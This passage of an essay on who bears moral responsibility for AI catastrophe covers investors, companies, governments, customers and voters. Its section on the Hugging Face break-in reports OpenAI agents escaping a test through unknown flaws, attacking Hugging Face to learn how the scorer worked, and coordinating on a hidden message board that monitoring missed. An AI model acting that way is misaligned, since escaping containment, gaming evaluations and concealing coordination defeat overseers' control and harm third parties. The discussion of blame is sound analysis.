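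A buyer might take all this for boilerplate, and the wording makes that more likely. thezvi complains that existential risk gets only a brief mention, and that the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Much of the rest of the prospectus treats disaster as a business problem. It warns, for example, that progress might outpace the company's ability to evaluate its models, which could harm the business. An investment analyst quoted in the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) likewise thought the more immediate question was whether misbehaving models would stop the company from growing.

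Buyers were not put off. The company sold far more shares than it had planned, at a price above its target range, and the shares rose 17 percent on the first day. A shareholder can lose no more than she paid, and if everyone dies, it won't matter to her what she owned. Investors therefore have no reason to factor the risk of extinction into the share price, and their demand for the shares isn't evidence that they think the danger is small.

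Under the formula, the warning makes investors more responsible because it gives them knowledge. If the early investor in the table read the prospectus and then invested the same amount again to the same effect, an RF of 0.9 instead of 0.6 would raise the second investment's score from 11.4 to 17.1. An index-fund holder who read all 335 pages might also go from 0.1 to 0.9, but their score would still be close to zero, because knowledge matters in proportion to what a person can do with it.

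The company's own responsibility does not fall as its investors' rises. A risk warning in a prospectus helps protect the seller from lawsuits by buyers who lose money, because they accepted that risk. But they could not accept it on behalf of everyone else the company puts at risk. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. An investor who took the warning seriously would have wanted to know how much the company spends on reducing the danger. The draft filing gave no figure. Anthropic had said separately that in one sample week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power in its AI research.

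### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape from a test and break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human decided on the attack. Hindustan Times reports that the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR, which investigated, found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scorer worked.

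Complicity therefore seems not to apply, since it requires a main wrongdoer and it is doubtful that an AI agent can be one. Braham and van Hees call this kind of gap a responsibility void, where several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. They distinguish it from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The break-in looks like a void only if the wrong is the attack itself. If the wrong is running a dangerous test without adequate containment, the people who did that share a fragmented responsibility for it.

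Whoever set the task is responsible for asking capable agents to find ways into computer systems, and for using a scoring method the agents might try to game. Such tests have a good purpose, since a company needs to know what its models can do before it sells them. Whoever approved the safeguards is responsible for trusting the barriers around the test. The flaws in those barriers were unknown, but this is only a partial excuse, because a strong hacking agent might find unknown flaws. A careful reviewer would have asked what would happen if the barriers failed. The people who set the timetable, and those who decided how many people would watch the test, are responsible for whether anyone had time to ask that question.

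Apparently nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack in time. According to the company's technical report, it ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a board they weren't supposed to have. That so much went unnoticed suggests the monitoring was weak. The people who designed it or refused to pay for more should be questioned before the junior engineer who happened to be on duty.

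Each of them would bear more responsibility if it happened again, because after July everyone involved knew that agents could get out of a test and that staff could miss it. When another OpenAI model reached the internet through a configuration error in September, the harm was smaller, but not having expected it was a much weaker excuse.

### Whether to shame everyone who works there

Some campaigners think that grading is a mistake and that people should treat any job at a frontier AI company as shameful. In their view, grading lets everyone excuse themselves. The pretraining researcher blames the chief executive, the chief executive blames his competitors, and the safety researcher thinks she is working against the danger. Yet the company needs its lawyers, recruiters and safety staff as well as its engineers. People can also apply a blanket stigma without knowing what each employee does,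 just as few people ask which department someone at a cigarette company works in.

Stigma can also be expensive for an employer. Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber (2020), in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work*, found that jobs people regard as immoral pay more, both in labour-market records and in a laboratory experiment. A company that had to pay extra for every recruit would grow more slowly, though one with $131 billion in the bank could afford to do so for a long time. Wiblin's claim that executives fear losing staff also suggests that stigma can hurt employers.

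But the same research found that the people who mind immoral behaviour least are the most likely to take such jobs. An effective stigma would drive out the employees who sign petitions, report failed tests and resign in public, and leave the most dangerous systems to people who don't care. The comparison with cigarettes is weak because a factory manager's conscience matters little to a smoker, while the conscience of the people monitoring an AI model for escape attempts may matter a great deal.

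Blanket shame is also unfair because it treats a payroll clerk and a chief executive the same when their responsibility differs enormously. Campaigners could answer that a little unfairness to well-paid people is justified if it reduces the risk of extinction. That would be a strong answer if the unfairness were necessary, but it probably isn't, because a company depends far more on a few hundred people than on the rest, and outsiders can usually tell who they are. Friends and universities can stop admiring people who lead the company or make its models more powerful, and ask safety staff what they have changed, without shaming employees like the clerk.

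Safety staff shouldn't be exempt from questions about their responsibility, since anyone could then avoid those questions by taking the title "safety researcher". Disapproval has to end when a person leaves or the company changes its conduct, because otherwise it gives nobody a reason to do either.

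## Dividing responsibility among builders, governments, users and the public

AI companies could not go on training dangerous models for long if governments forbade it or customers stopped paying, so the companies' employees can fairly ask why they should take all the blame. Officials can reply that they never asked for the technology, and customers can say they only wanted help with everyday tasks. Responsibility for the atomic bomb was easier to assign, because the US government paid for it, owned it and decided to use it.

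### Truman and Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer met President Truman in the Oval Office on 25 October 1945. Nobody recorded the conversation, and Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023) notes that historians can only guess at the words. By most accounts Oppenheimer said he felt he had blood on his hands, which annoyed the president. Six months later Truman complained about the visit in a memo to Dean Acheson of the State Department (cited in Bunk's *Blood on Our Hands*). Truman later said he had told Oppenheimer that the blood was on Truman's hands and to let him worry about it. In another version, he said he had replied that it would all come out in the wash.

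Truman had the authority to forbid the attack, so he was right to claim responsibility for it. But he decided less than the claim suggests. He became president in April 1945 knowing almost nothing about the bomb. According to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Stimson and Groves briefed him on 25 April in a meeting of no more than 45 minutes. Groves remembered Truman interrupting constantly and complaining that he didn't like to read papers.

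Other officials chose the kind of target. Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* quotes the Interim Committee as wanting a target near "homes or other buildings most susceptible to damage", so its members knew they were proposing to kill civilians. Groves later described Truman's part as a decision not to interfere with existing plans. On 10 August, after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more bombs be dropped without his express permission, an order he could have given in July.

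### Why blame is not a fixed sum

Truman's responsibility for using the bomb did not relieve Oppenheimer of his own for building it and advising its military use, though Truman spoke as if taking the blame himself would do so. When several defendants owe a victim compensation, every dollar one pays reduces what the others owe, but one person's blame doesn't reduce another's. A decorator who leaves a client's door unlocked is partly to blame if a thief gets in, but the thief is no less guilty.

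Contributions to a risk can add up to more than the risk itself. Suppose there is a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if a company trains a certain model and the government allows it, and no risk if either refuses. Each could remove the whole risk by refusing, so each is responsible for all 10 percentage points.

Learning about someone else's part sometimes reduces a person's blame, because it changes what we think that person knew or could have done. If a company lied to a regulator about a failed safety test, the regulator is less to blame for approving the model. If the regulator was just lazy, the company is no less to blame, since it knew about the failed test and could have held the model back. An executive who says the government should have stopped him therefore has to explain why he couldn't have stopped on his own. He may have an excuse if stopping alone would have made things worse,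 but the government's failure to stop him is not itself an excuse.

### When no state has ordered the work

A physicist at Los Alamos could say that his government had asked for the weapon in wartime, and that voters could punish the president who used it. This was a partial excuse, because officials had some right to decide on the public's behalf but had hidden the project from the public and most of Congress.

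AI engineers can't excuse themselves by saying that the government is responsible, because private firms began the work and choose its pace, and no president has told the engineers that the responsibility is his. Executives therefore have to answer for starting the work as well as for carrying it out. The government's main fault, if it has one, is allowing them to do so. People usually judge a failure to act less harshly than an act, but not when someone's job was to act. For example, a food inspector who never visits a factory is more to blame for a poisoned batch than a shopper who didn't notice the smell.

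The American government also buys AI for its armed forces, and President Trump treats the industry as vital to competition with other countries. Yet in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, his administration agreed to let the company sell a powerful AI chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Approving these sales makes it harder for the administration to argue that the United States can't slow down because China would catch up.

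### Five tests for each group

We can ask the same five questions about a group as about an individual builder: what it knew, how much it contributed, whether it could stop the danger, what it gains, and whether it chose to be involved. Knowledge and contribution matter most for blame. The power to stop the danger matters most for what a group has to do next. Benefit and choice help decide how much sacrifice it is fair to ask of the group.

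| Group | Knowledge | Contribution | Power to stop | Benefit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | High: they see failed tests first | High: they train and release the models | High over their own work, low over rivals | High: profits, shares and influence | High: nobody made them start |
| Governments with a frontier company on their territory | Medium: they hear the warnings but see few test results | Medium: they permit the work and buy its products | High: they can bind every company there | Medium: taxes and military strength | Medium: officials chose a job that includes protecting the public |
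| Business users | Low to medium: large ones can ask questions before buying | Low singly, high together | Low: they can set conditions or change supplier | Medium: cheaper work | Medium: competitors may leave them little choice |
| Private users | Low: most know only the product | Tiny | Almost none singly | Low: convenience | Medium: some employers require it |
| Citizens who neither build nor use AI | Low | Almost none | Almost none singly, but a majority of voters can change a government | Low so far, perhaps better medicine later | None: nobody asked them |

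AI companies rank first on every test except the power to stop, because governments have powers that no company has. A government with no frontier company in its country has much less power, but it can still refuse to buy a model or allow it into the country.

### Whether governments have a duty to regulate

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one, but a law can slow both. That is the main reason to think governments that fail to regulate commit a wrong of their own, rather than merely overlooking someone else's. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires governments to act. Under the precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, a government may not put off preventing serious and irreversible harm just because scientists are uncertain. Druzin and colleagues consider this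 a general principle of international law. They combine it with the right to life, which they think requires states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. If they are right, states must reduce the risk of extinction from AI even before anyone has proved that the risk exists.

Lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. It also doesn't specify how strict the rules should be, and a critic could object that delaying AI leads to deaths too, though humanity can recover from a delay. Enforcement is a bigger problem. The United States ratified the main treaty on the right to life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, on the understanding that American courts would not apply it directly, and China has signed but never ratified it. The argument is more convincing as a moral one than as a legal one. Governments already require carmakers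 to crash-test their cars, so they can't claim that protecting people from dangerous products isn't their responsibility.

By early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI. Trump has dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces" (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). He encourages "self-policing", and the accord he signed with company heads in September is voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). His December 2025 executive order also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replies that states stepped in because Congress hadn't acted (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

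The federal government can't plausibly claim that it lacks the power to restrict access to AI models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export restrictions led Anthropic to suspend access to two models from June 12, 2026 until the end of the month.

Existing AI laws mostly require companies to assess and disclose risks. In California, the largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York has a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets much the same requirements for developers as its code of practice, and the EU can also order a model off the market. Neither California nor the EU requires companies to get permission before training a model.

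Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new ones. Trump could veto it, but the public would then at least know who had decided against the rules. With at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override him.

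### Companies that help write the rules

Companies help governments decide how to regulate. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, is unusually good evidence of what one company wanted. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk that met California's legal thresholds for a catastrophe. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

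Wiblin points out that an order to stop would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again. He also couldn't tell whether a credible 10 percent chance of extinction in the next year would count as "present or impending", as the draft required. If that is doubtful, Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within a decade would be even less likely to meet the test.

The draft also let companies pay the outside evaluators who checked their models, and it set no standards for those evaluators. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expected evaluators to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026) concluded in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

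That may be too harsh. Bullock also called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier companies had done. Anthropic had reason not to want officials to have wide discretion, since the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February. But that concern doesn't explain why only the commerce secretary, a member of the same administration, could ask the court for an order. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general apply too. The judge would still be a check on political abuse, but one official's inaction could no longer protect a dangerous project.

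Companies often lose fights over AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Legislators can say no, so lobbying doesn't excuse the ones who give in. A company that persuades them to pass a weak law also can't later defend itself by saying that it complied with that law.

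### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their minds. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, the experts rated seven groups from 1 to 5 on how responsible each group was for addressing it and how exposed each was to it.

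The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies the same for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3 for responsibility but 4 or 5 for exposure. Users were about as exposed and had at most moderate responsibility. Developers scored 3 or 4 for exposure, mainly because they risked lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations.

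Economists call it moral hazard when people who control a danger don't bear all of the harm it could cause. Saeri and colleagues note that aviation has a similar gap between the passengers exposed to the danger and the engineers and regulators responsible for it, but enforced standards and legal liability give those responsible strong reasons to be careful. AI has few such rules so far. The gap is widest for catastrophes that fall short of extinction, because extinction would also kill the executives, although they would already have profited. The study counted anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic.

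The ratings show who the experts thought should act, not who deserves blame. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, and asked for one rating of all three. They didn't ask the experts to consider what each group knew, gained or chose. A fire brigade would rate highly under this definition for a fire it didn't start. Of the experts, 79 percent came from Europe or North America, and some had volunteered for the survey. Still, it is significant that they assigned most of the responsibility to two groups when they could have spread it across seven. Saeri and colleagues worry that those two could fail together if companies under competitive pressure persuade governments to weaken the rules.

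### What customers pay for

*It's Not the AI* (Steffen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers users ten commandments and concludes that the responsible use of AI is "up to each of us". Its advice about checking answers and not letting children depend on chatbots is good, but careful users couldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out were in OpenAI's own test.

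However, customers help pay for the next model. Suppose a woman spends $240 a year on a subscription from a company with sales of $48 billion, or one 200-millionth of its revenue. If the company adds a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of extinction that year, it causes 20 million expected deaths, and her proportional share is 0.1 expected deaths.

Her proportional share greatly overstates the difference she makes. Some of her money pays for the computing that answers her questions, and investors would fund most of the training without her. If cancelling would prevent only a hundredth of her proportional share, the figure falls to 0.001. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or roughly 0.00017 deaths per licensed driver. The AI numbers are invented, and someone who thinks the danger is a thousand times smaller should divide the result by a thousand. On either view,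 she is more like a motorist than a builder. She owes some care, and if two products suit her equally well, she should buy from the company with the better safety record.

A bank that spends $24 million a year on an AI model pays the developer as much as 100,000 subscribers at $20 a month, and it can negotiate. It could refuse to sign a contract until outside evaluators had tested the model. The bank also decides whether the model can move money or only draft letters, so it is responsible for the access it gives. Government departments are large customers too, and could set the same conditions without waiting for Congress.

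### People with little say

Most Americans could not have objected to the bomb before it was used, because they didn't know their taxes were paying for it. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85 percent approved of its use. That approval may have been a moral mistake, but it came after the attacks and so can't have helped cause them.

People have heard the warnings about AI, and many want its development to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites a November exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, though some of them were probably thinking about electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which suggests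 that people will act when they are given a way to do so.

Sharma and Monalisa complain that AI companies make their most consequential decisions in organisations that citizens can't see into and can hardly influence. It would be unfair to blame a voter for failing to stop a training run she had never heard of. She might deserve a little blame if she believed the warnings but didn't bother to vote, since voting takes so little effort. A majority that knowingly kept electing candidates who opposed any safety rules would deserve more blame, though people who voted against those candidates would not share it.

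Campaigns can make small efforts more effective. AP describes a new group, Irreplaceable, that wants to halt all frontier AI development and has modelled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. One could reasonably expect an American who fears AI to give an evening or a few dollars to such a campaign, or to one with a milder aim. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot and can't vote in any country where a frontier company works bears no blame.
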